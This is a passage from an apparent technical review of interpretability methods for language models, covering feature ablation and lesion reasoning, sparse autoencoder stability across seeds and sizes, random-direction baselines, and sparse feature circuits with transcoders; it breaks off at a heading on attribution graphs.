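The label may be wrong even when the ablation is clean. Suppose the "plural subject" feature actually responds to words ending in "s". Under either explanation, it would be active on "the secretaries" and removing it could harm agreement. Testing subjects such as "the children" and "the boss" would distinguish the two explanations. A very selective feature also isn't necessarily important. Munigety's feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the other person, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. For "Jane", the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16 logits. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, a rough figure because there were only ten features.

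Finally, the feature may affect behaviours that nobody measured, which was a large part of the problem in a well-known experiment on a computer chip.

### The lesioned microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long inferred what brain areas do from the effects of lesions, or localized damage. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this reasoning on a simulation of a processor that engineers already understand, the 1970s chip used in the Atari games console. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 affected some games but not others, and some stopped only one game.

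These transistors perform simple operations such as adding bits, so Jonas and Kording describe it as "grossly misleading" to call one a Donkey Kong transistor. A game fails without a particular transistor because it happens to depend on that operation, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern with other games. Likewise, if ablating a feature impairs only verb agreement out of five tested behaviours, the feature may do something more general that the other four did not require.

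Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesion results would have meant more if they could have isolated one function, for example by having the processor perform the same arithmetic operation at every step. Researchers who study language models can get closer to this than neuroscientists can, by using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, but predicting even one token involves many computations.

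Davies defends lesion reasoning as an inference to the best explanation. On this view, a double dissociation can support one theory over another even though other explanations remain possible, and it was never meant to prove that separate modules exist. Despite his prawns and peanuts example, Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence against a theory if no model of that type can reproduce it. Medler and colleagues' results also offer some support for using lesions. In a network they trained on a different problem, removing units with more sharply varying activations caused more errors, with an R² of 0.78.

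Ablation experiments on language models also avoid some of the difficulties of studying patients. Davies explains that neuropsychologists must assume that healthy people share the same mental architecture and that damage doesn't reorganise it. In an ablation experiment, every removal starts from the same model, and the weights stay fixed, so the model can't relearn the task. The defence is convincing, but it makes the value of a clean result depend on how many rival explanations other tests have excluded.

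### Tests that would support modularity

The most direct test is a table showing how much ablating each feature damages each behaviour, for many features and behaviours. If the model is modular, we should be able to order the rows and columns so that the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, with values near zero elsewhere. Several features may share a block, since a module can have more than one part. Medler and colleagues' table fails this test, because no ordering separates the effects of the first four units.

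The values outside the blocks need small margins of error, because failing to detect damage doesn't show that there is none. The features should also be active during the behaviours that ablating them is supposed to leave intact. The table should include a broad measure, such as the change in the model's predictions on ordinary text, to look for unexpected damage.

A block-diagonal table matches Sternberg's (1999) definition of modularity in mental processes. Two parts are modular if one manipulation changes the first but not the second, and another manipulation does the reverse. Sternberg adds that when a measure reflects both parts, we usually also have to test a rule for how they combine. This applies to logits, since many features can contribute to a logit.

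Removing features together as well as separately helps test whether a model is modular. If it is, removing two features from different blocks should harm each behaviour exactly as much as removing that behaviour's own feature alone. Features within a block may combine by an additive, AND or OR rule without making the model less modular, because their interaction doesn't affect other behaviours.

Joint ablation can also show that a group of features matters even when each member has little effect alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine features reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left it at 93.6% on average. The group is necessary for the task but may not be specific to it, because the paper also reports that some features recur across tasks.

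Testing a circuit for faithfulness, by keeping it and ablating the rest, can give a different answer from removing it. Chen and colleagues consider a circuit with four inputs whose output is:

output = (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄)

With all four inputs present, the output is 2. Keeping only A₁, A₂ and A₃ still gives 2, so this circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing those three leaves A₄, which still produces 1. Removing A₁, A₃ and A₄ brings the output to 0, but keeping only those three gives 1. A good circuit should preserve the full output when kept alone and bring the output to 0 when removed, which here requires all four inputs. A faithful circuit also need not be unique, since A₁, A₂ and A₄ are as faithful as A₁, A₂ and A₃.

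Removing a feature takes it out of the input to every later part of the model that uses it. Cutting a single connection takes it out of the input to one later part and leaves the other inputs unchanged. If removing the plural feature harms both agreement and parentheses, but cutting one connection harms only agreement, then the feature reaches the two behaviours by at least partly separate routes, and someone editing the model could change one without the other. In a modular model, connections between blocks should be few, and cutting them should have little effect.

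The last test is whether the autoencoder's particular directions matter. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows, for a simple linear autoencoder, that good reconstruction can't settle this. Let the columns of W be k perpendicular directions of length one, and let Q be any rotation of k coordinates. The rotated directions W′ = WQ reconstruct every activation identically, because:

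W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Single ablations, however, can give very different results depending on the axes. Suppose an activation is (2, 0), with the first coordinate used for agreement and the second for parentheses. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 0) and affects only agreement. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, removing the component along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1) and affects both. Removing both coordinates leaves (0, 0) with either set of axes, so ablating the whole set can't show which axes are better.

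Real sparse autoencoders are nonlinear and their directions overlap, so the proof doesn't apply to them exactly, but the comparison is still useful. Researchers can choose random coordinates within the subspace that a group of features spans and make the same damage table. If the table for the learned features is no closer to block-diagonal than the tables for random coordinates, its structure is not evidence that those features are the model's parts.

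Counting influential features is a much weaker test. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) replaced a trained autoencoder's output directions with random perpendicular ones and counted the features whose estimated effect passed a fixed threshold. The count fell from 328 to 225, so arbitrary directions still produced more than two-thirds of the original count.

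## What happens when single features are removed, and does it depend on the autoencoder?

Removing one feature from a language model usually has a measurable effect on the output, but the effect is often tiny and can differ several-fold between two autoencoders for the same model. The main evidence is a study by Cho and colleagues of features that respond to a single word, such as "sovereign" or "triangle", and its close variants. These features are easier to compare across autoencoders than most, because researchers can look for the feature that responds to the same word in each.

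### Ablating single-word features

The study covers six language models and three families of autoencoders. The first family, GemmaScope, is a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The second, LlamaScope, is a collection for Llama models, which its makers trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU. The third uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

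Cho and colleagues chose the features by their directions. For each feature, they computed the cosine similarity between its direction and every token's input embedding, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature qualified if its best match had a similarity above 0.2 and stood out clearly from the second best. If the two highest similarities are c₁ and c₂, the gap is:

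gap = (c₁ − c₂) / c₁

Similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, give a gap of 0.5. Only features with gaps in the top 1% for their layer qualified, which left at most 328 per layer. The researchers then removed each feature on 4,096 passages of web text and took three measurements:

- Necessity is the fall in the word's logit at the output, compared with the fall after removing control features of similar strength.
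- Anchoring is disturbance further on in the model. Multiplying a later layer's activation by the model's final matrix shows how highly that layer already ranks the word. A layer counts as anchoring if removing its single-word features changes this readout in at least one later layer, significantly more than removing controls does.
- Recovery is the share of features whose word stays within twice its original rank at the edited layer.

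The results for the seven combinations of model and family that they tested at full depth were:

| Model and family | Layers with a significant fall in the logit | Median change in the logit | Anchoring layers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
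| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

The word's logit fell significantly more than under the controls in 178 of the 208 layers, after a correction for the number of tests. Gemma-3-1B accounts for 24 of the 30 exceptions. This is good evidence that single-word features affect the model's output, and that the effect is not only due to the size of the subtracted vector.

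The median control changed the logit by 0.0012 at most, so the test could pick up differences of a few thousandths, and detecting a difference is not evidence that the effect is large. In five of the seven combinations, the median single-word feature lowered its word's logit by less than 0.006. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.006 reduces the odds of the word by about 0.6%, and even a fall of 0.1 reduces them by only about 10%.

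The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of features have much larger effects. In the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, the mean fall was 0.26 with GemmaScope and 0.18 with BatchTopK. The effect also depends on the kind of word. Features for content nouns make up about half of the total. Removing one lowered the logit by 0.06 on average, and only 13% of them moved it by more than 0.1. For function words such as "the", the mean fall was 0.22, and 38% of features moved the logit by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the figures were 0.52 and 58%.

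The controls may also make the effects look more distinctive than they are. Matching the controls for average strength doesn't ensure they are active on the same tokens, and in two of the seven combinations their median effect was zero to five decimal places.

The study also tests whether features are necessary, but not whether their effects are specific. It mainly measures the logit of one word, so it can't show whether removing the feature for "triangle" also changes the logits of "square" or "angle".

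### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, early ablations mostly disturbed later layers and late ones mostly changed the output. Cho and colleagues present this as a division of roles between early and late features, but in their own results for Llama-3.1-8B, early ablations changed the output most. The mean fall in the logit was 1.83 at layer 1, between 0.44 and 0.99 from layer 2 to layer 22, and only 0.11 at layer 30. Gemma-2-9B showed a third pattern, with mean falls of about 0.2 in the first two layers, no more than 0.04 in the next dozen or so, and as high as 0.62 near the end. The depth pattern has therefore been found only in some models with some autoencoders, and a researcher who ablates features in a new model can't assume that late ablations will change the output most.

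### Are LlamaScope features redundant?

Recovery was 96–98% for the two LlamaScope combinations and 62–71% for most of the others, and far fewer LlamaScope layers were anchoring. Cho and colleagues conclude that GemmaScope and BatchTopK features are causally important, while LlamaScope features are "locally redundant". Redundancy here means that the rest of the activation at the edited layer still points to the word, not that later layers repair the damage.

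The conclusion that Llama-3.1-8B's features are redundant is hard to reconcile with the logits, because these features had by far the largest effects on the output. Removing one lowered its word's logit in 88% of cases and moved it by more than 0.1 in 70%. What remained at the edited layer evidently couldn't replace the feature in the later computation. The DeepSeek model's features come from the same family and had nearly the same recovery rate, but their median effect was more than a hundred times smaller.

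The recovery measure is part of the difficulty. A word that starts in the bottom half of the ranking can't fall to twice its rank, so it always counts as recovered. The readout also depends on the model's word vectors. The Gemma models use the same vectors for input and output, but Llama-3.1-8B uses two separate sets, so a direction that resembles the input vector for "triangle" might not raise that word's score when multiplied by the output matrix. Removing the direction would then hardly change the word's rank at that layer, and high recovery could be due to the Llama models rather than LlamaScope.

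Another check suggests that some of the redundancy is real. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single-word feature lowered the logit by an average of 1.91. Removing control features, the others whose directions were closest to the same word's embedding, lowered it by 1.32. Several features at that layer therefore seem to affect the same word, even though the controls' directions were much less similar to its embedding than the single-word features' directions were.

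The larger problem is that no model in the study had both LlamaScope and another family of autoencoders. Any difference between LlamaScope and the rest might come from the models, their tokenizers or their training data. The exception in the table, GemmaScope's 91% recovery rate on Gemma-3-1B, strengthens this concern. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that these factors vary together and base their argument on comparisons within one model.

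### Two autoencoders for the same model

GemmaScope and BatchTopK autoencoders both exist for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which both had a feature for the same word at the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers almost twice as much as removing the GemmaScope feature. It also moved the word an average of 278 places in the token ranking, compared with 196 for GemmaScope. Recovery was nearly the same, at 68% and 66%.

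Removing similar features from different autoencoders can have very different effects. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the GemmaScope and BatchTopK autoencoders each have a feature whose direction matches "al", as in "et al." Removing the GemmaScope feature lowered the logit by 0.38, while removing the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. The two features may not respond to quite the same text, though, because their automatic labels differ ("the word et" and "et al. citation abbreviation").

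BatchTopK makes features compete for a limited number of active slots and JumpReLU does not, so competition might explain BatchTopK's stronger effects. To test this, the researchers compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders of equal size at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, using 142 words that both could represent. This time JumpReLU had the stronger effect. Removing one of its features moved the word by 311 places on average, compared with 200 for TopK. The comparison covers only one layer and the difference is modest (p = 0.036), but it counts against competition as the explanation.

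Results can also differ between two JumpReLU autoencoders. Removing GemmaScope's features at that layer did much less damage than removing those of the other JumpReLU autoencoder, with medians of 0.51 and 2.06 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Cho and colleagues point out that GemmaScope, unlike the other autoencoder, keeps every feature direction at length one. Length alone can't be the cause, since a direction twice as long with half the activation makes the same contribution, but the constraint may change what the autoencoder learns.

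Sparsity matters as well, at least for TopK. These are the mean changes in the logit at layer 1 for autoencoders that allow different numbers of active features per token:

| Type | Active features per token | Mean change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | −0.152 |
| TopK | 50 | −0.094 |
| TopK | 75 | −0.060 |
| TopK | 100 | −0.036 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 |

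The model is the same in every row, yet a training setting changes the apparent importance of a single-word feature by a factor of four. The JumpReLU figures show no such trend, which counts against the explanation that each feature reconstructs more when fewer are active, so that removing one takes more away. The remaining candidates are the training text, the number of features and other details of the training recipe, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

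Some features are less sensitive to the choice of autoencoder. For words from code and mathematics, ablations with GemmaScope and BatchTopK disturbed the same number of later layers, to within two, 93% of the time, compared with 48% for content words and 29% for function words. The study's advice to repeat an ablation after changing autoencoders is sensible, especially for common words.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

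There are good reasons to think that different autoencoders often find different features. This makes the dependence on training more worrying than it would be if they all found the same features and only gave them different strengths.

The effect of removing a feature depends partly on the autoencoder's size, because one feature in a small autoencoder can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, that split into three in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. Removing the original feature affects all base64 text, whereas removing the digit feature affects only part of it. The same model can therefore seem to have one general component or three specialised ones.

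Chanin and colleagues described a related problem called feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with "L" and a specific feature for "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with "L".

The sparsity penalty explains why training might favour this. Suppose the activation on "lion" is (1, 1), where the first coordinate represents the initial letter and the second represents the animal. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower when the "lion" feature also represents the initial letter and the "L" feature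 stays inactive.

This can make ablation results misleading in two ways. Removing the "L" feature on "lion" changes nothing, even though the model may well be using the initial letter. Removing the "lion" feature damages information about both the animal and the spelling, which the model may process separately.

The same saving can lead an autoencoder to merge unrelated properties. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one could learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that a blue square activates one feature instead of two. Removing the "blue square" feature would then disrupt both colour and shape, making the network look less modular than it is.

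The effect of removing a feature can also depend on whether the autoencoder allows negative activations. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't, so they need separate features for the two ends of a scale. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes an autoencoder that does, and shows a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Removing that feature would affect sentences about either, whereas removing one of the two features in a standard autoencoder would affect only one kind of sentence.

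These examples show that the boundaries between features depend partly on what the autoencoder can represent with few active features. The features are still not false, since digits in base64 are a real property of the text and a coarse description can be as accurate as a fine one. Absorption may be less common in some settings. Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of it in their own autoencoders, which they trained on MLP outputs, though they note that the available test was not designed for that kind of activation.

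### Is there a canonical set of features?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested for completeness by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller autoencoder lacked the information those features carry, but if it gets worse, the smaller one already had that information and now represents it twice.

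The experiments used eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, adding a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one tended to improve the reconstruction if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature already there, and tended to harm it if the similarity to any of them was higher. The larger autoencoders had therefore captured new information as well as finer versions of old features. Some of their features also resembled several features in the smaller one at once, as a feature that merged "blue" and "square" would.

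One experiment tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder takes each direction as input, as if it were an activation vector, and is trained to rebuild it from a few simpler directions. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of these parts resembled features in smaller autoencoders.

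This is strong evidence against the idea that a large enough autoencoder will produce a complete, final list of a model's features, because a small autoencoder misses some features and a large one merges others. It is weaker evidence about what the model uses in its computations. The "Einstein" direction is geometrically close to a sum of other directions, but a later neuron might respond to the direction as a whole, in which case "Einstein" would still be a working part of the model. Finding out whether the model uses the whole direction or its parts would require intervening on the parts.

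Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend either looking for them by other methods or trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The second option is reasonable for changing a model's behaviour but less satisfactory for finding out whether the model is modular, because choosing the size that gives the cleanest ablations would bias the result towards modularity.

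### The same autoencoder with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose changed only the random initialization, which, unlike an autoencoder's size, is not a deliberate choice. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then matched the two autoencoders' features one-to-one to maximize total similarity.

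Paulo and Belrose compared features by their directions and by the encoder weights that determine when they activate. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Training more autoencoders helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so a good label doesn't guarantee that a second training run would produce the same feature. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters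 inside longer words, often in other languages.

Paulo and Belrose found that features from different runs overlap less when the autoencoders are larger. This counts against one possible defense of sparse autoencoders, that each run finds a different sample of real features because no autoencoder has room for them all. If that were true, larger autoencoders should overlap more. But splitting could also lower the overlap by giving larger autoencoders more ways to divide the same activations.

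Other replies are stronger. Autoencoders that use ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones in the same study, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU autoencoders found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap. Groups of features may be more stable than their members. According to Li, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces features span recur across seeds even where single features do not. That would preserve claims about what a group of features does, but not claims about which single feature does it.

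Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations rather than listing the features "truly used" by the model. They measured directions and encoder weights, so their results don't show how much the effects of ablation differ between seeds. Two features with a similarity of 0.6 would count as unshared, but removing either might have much the same effect on the output.

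### Do trained features beat random ones?

The most radical criticism is that the learned directions may hardly matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true directions were known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

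The artificial problem may be unusually hard, since it has one active direction for every five dimensions. The same researchers' autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B typically had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 14. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the artificial directions when all were equally common, and the directions were independent of one another, which should have made them easier to find. The experiment at least shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when most of its features are wrong.

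Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some of their weights at or near random values. One version had fixed random directions, and another had fixed random encoder weights. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They compared these with normal autoencoders on several standard tests, including one of causal editing, where the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

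These are the scores for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels were about as accurate for the soft-frozen version as for the normal one (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines "match" the fully trained autoencoders, but this overstates how well most of the baselines did. Across all their comparisons on three layers of two models, normal training was significantly better in 30 of 30 cases for variance explained, 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

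The soft-frozen version, which does match on editing, is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so soft-frozen directions can move a long way towards useful ones. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a perpendicular direction. The editing score then fell only to 0.68, compared with 0.55 for completely random directions. This suggests that a fairly small learned component is enough for the test, but it doesn't show that no learning is needed.

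The editing test also differs from single-feature ablation because it trains a mask to select which of an autoencoder's 73,728 features to transfer from one word to another. With so many features available, a suitable combination may exist even if no single feature corresponds to anything the model uses. Good scores for random features therefore undermine the test as evidence for learned features, but they don't show that a particular feature's ablation effect is an accident. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and offer the frozen versions as a minimum standard for new designs to beat.

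Li made a more direct comparison in image encoders by ablating a feature and, separately, its closest match in an autoencoder trained with another seed. The two ablations had nearly the same effect for 12–70% of pairs, depending on the encoder, layer and autoencoder size, but for none when the second autoencoder had random directions. Random directions can therefore do well on a benchmark without reproducing the effect of any particular learned feature.

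## How are features joined into circuits, and how well do the circuits reproduce the model?

To join features into a circuit, researchers estimate how much each feature affects a behaviour, keep the most influential ones, and then estimate how much these affect one another. In a small model, fewer than 100 features and error terms can reproduce most of the behaviour on a simple grammatical task. In a commercial model, a related method gave its developers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both tests provide more evidence about the features than about the connections between them, which are what serial composition is a claim about.

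### Building a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues introduced the method that most later work builds on. They trained autoencoders for every attention layer, every MLP and the residual stream after every layer of Pythia-70M. Each feature or error term at each token position is a candidate node for the circuit.

For subject–verb agreement, the method compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". The metric m is the log-probability of the verb that fits the altered prompt ("has") minus that of the verb that fits the original ("have"). The procedure is:

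1. Run both prompts and record the value of every node.
2. Estimate how much m would change on the original prompt if one node took its value from the altered prompt. Do this for every node, using integrated gradients.
3. Average the effects over many pairs and keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold, whether it is positive or negative.
4. Estimate the effect of each connection between the remaining nodes, and keep the connections that exceed a second threshold.

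For a connection from an earlier node u to a later node d, the estimate is:

effect of u → d = (u′ − u) × ∂d/∂u × ∂m/∂d

Here u and u′ are the earlier node's values on the original and altered prompts. Suppose a feature for plural subjects has activation 2 after "The secretaries" and 0 after "The secretary". Each unit of this activation adds 0.5 to a later feature for plural verbs, and each unit of that later feature lowers m by 0.4. The connection's effect is (0 − 2) × 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.4, so this route accounts for a shift of 0.4 towards "has".

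Some of the influence between the residual streams of neighbouring layers travels through the attention and MLP nodes in between. The circuit already includes those routes, so the method subtracts their influence from the connection between the residual streams to avoid counting it twice.

### From the subject to the verb

One of the resulting circuits determines whether the verb after "The athlete that the managers like" is singular or plural. The verb has to agree with "athlete", although the plural "managers" is closer. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for this circuit, which left 86 nodes, so that they could inspect each one by hand.

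The circuit has two routes. On the direct route, features in the word embeddings and the MLPs detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and then promote matching verb forms. The other route starts with the same detectors but also uses features that recognise the start of a relative clause. Attention then carries the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where it activates features that promote singular or plural verbs.

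This is a fairly clear case of serial composition, and its parts have understandable roles. Volunteers rated the interpretability of features from 0 to 100. The most influential features for this task averaged 62, compared with 53 for random features and 30 for the most influential neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they were probably more patient with odd features than most people would be. The circuit also shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for verbs after a prepositional phrase.

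A circuit for continuing numbered lists combines a general part with more specific ones. In one example, the model has to predict "4" after "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3, Chapter". Some features detect a repeated pattern that contains a "3" and copy the number forward. Others promote the successor of many numbers and letters. Together, they activate a later feature that turns "3" into "4" in lists of this kind. The researchers found this circuit and thousands of others automatically, but they describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

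### How much of the behaviour do the circuits reproduce?

Faithfulness compares the circuit C with the full model M and with the empty circuit ∅, in which every node has its average value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The 86-node circuit for relative clauses is small enough to read, but its faithfulness is 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour it describes. A circuit would have this faithfulness if, for example, the metric averaged 4 in the full model, 0 in the empty circuit and 0.84 in the circuit itself.

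Lower thresholds give larger and more faithful circuits. Marks and colleagues found that, averaged over four kinds of sentence, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes reproduced more than half of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to reproduce half. The 86-node circuit reproduces much less than this average, so faithfulness must either rise steeply near that size or vary a lot between kinds of sentence.

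The comparison with neurons is also less favourable to features than it looks, because one error node can carry far more information than one neuron. An error term is a vector, with 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M, while a neuron is a single number. The circuits rely partly on the information in these error terms, which no feature represents. When the researchers removed the error terms of the residual stream, performance suffered severely and even large circuits could no longer reproduce the full model. Removing the error terms of the attention layers and MLPs did less damage.

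Features do better on the completeness test, in which researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. Ablating only a few of the circuit's feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term left in place, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds. Error terms help the circuits reproduce the behaviour, but they can't produce it without the features.

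These scores also cover only layers 2 to 5, leaving out layers 0 and 1. This is reasonable because the earliest nodes often respond to specific words, and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit. But the scores therefore don't test the first steps of the circuit, where the model detects the subject.

### Removing gender from a classifier

A more practical test is whether people can use a circuit to change what a model does. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. Tests on balanced data showed that it had learned mostly gender.

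The researchers then found the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, which contained 67 features. They inspected each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as a feature for female-related words in biographies of women. They removed these 55 from the model, a procedure they call SHIFT. They chose which features to remove without using labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

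The following table shows accuracy on balanced data, where guessing gender would be right 50% of the time. The worst group is the one of the four gender and profession combinations that the classifier gets wrong most often.

| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining the classifier | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
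| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is the best evidence so far that features can be useful parts. People's descriptions of the features predicted the effect of removing them, and removing them separated two properties that were perfectly correlated in training. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the help of the missing labels worked much less well.

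The result supports a modest kind of modularity. It concerns a large group of features, so it doesn't show that any single one has an isolated effect. The experiment also didn't include a control that removed 55 random active features, although random removals would be unlikely to lower accuracy on gender and raise it on profession. And because the experiment measures only the classifier's output, it can't detect whether removing the 55 features damaged Pythia's own predictions about text.

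### Why an MLP gets in the way

The strength of the connections in these circuits depends on the prompt, which is a serious limitation. This is largely due to MLPs, because a feature is usually a combination of many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function to its input.

Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two earlier features. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, the neuron is off, and a small change in a does not affect its output. If a is still 0.5 but b is 1, the neuron is on, and each unit of a adds 1 to its output. The connection from a therefore has a strength of 0 on one prompt and 1 on another. A later feature may depend on a very large number of such neurons.

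*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a Polish-surname feature that helps activate a later feature on one prompt. We can't tell from this whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts would hide how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder. This is a wider network with sparse activations that learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

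loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ is the activation of feature i. The transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its target is MLP(x) instead of x. A feature's input direction eᵢ, a row of W_enc, determines when it activates, and its output direction dᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream. Transcoder features differ from autoencoder features, so results about transcoders don't automatically apply to autoencoders.

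The benefit is that a direct connection from feature i to feature j in a later layer now has a simple form:

contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

For example, if dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5), the fixed weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The earlier feature contributes 3 when its activation is 3 and 0.5 when its activation is 0.5. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so we can calculate the weight without running the model. A connection that passes through an attention head also depends on how strongly the head attends to the earlier token.

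Transcoders do not seem much worse than autoencoders in other respects. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders were at least roughly as sparse and accurate. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, the researchers could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

But a fixed weight doesn't always describe a connection that the model uses. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text, and then the connection has no effect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes names of games led to apparently unrelated features. These connections made more sense when the researchers also considered how often the features were active together, so in practice, understanding the connections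 still requires information about the text.

### Attribution graphs

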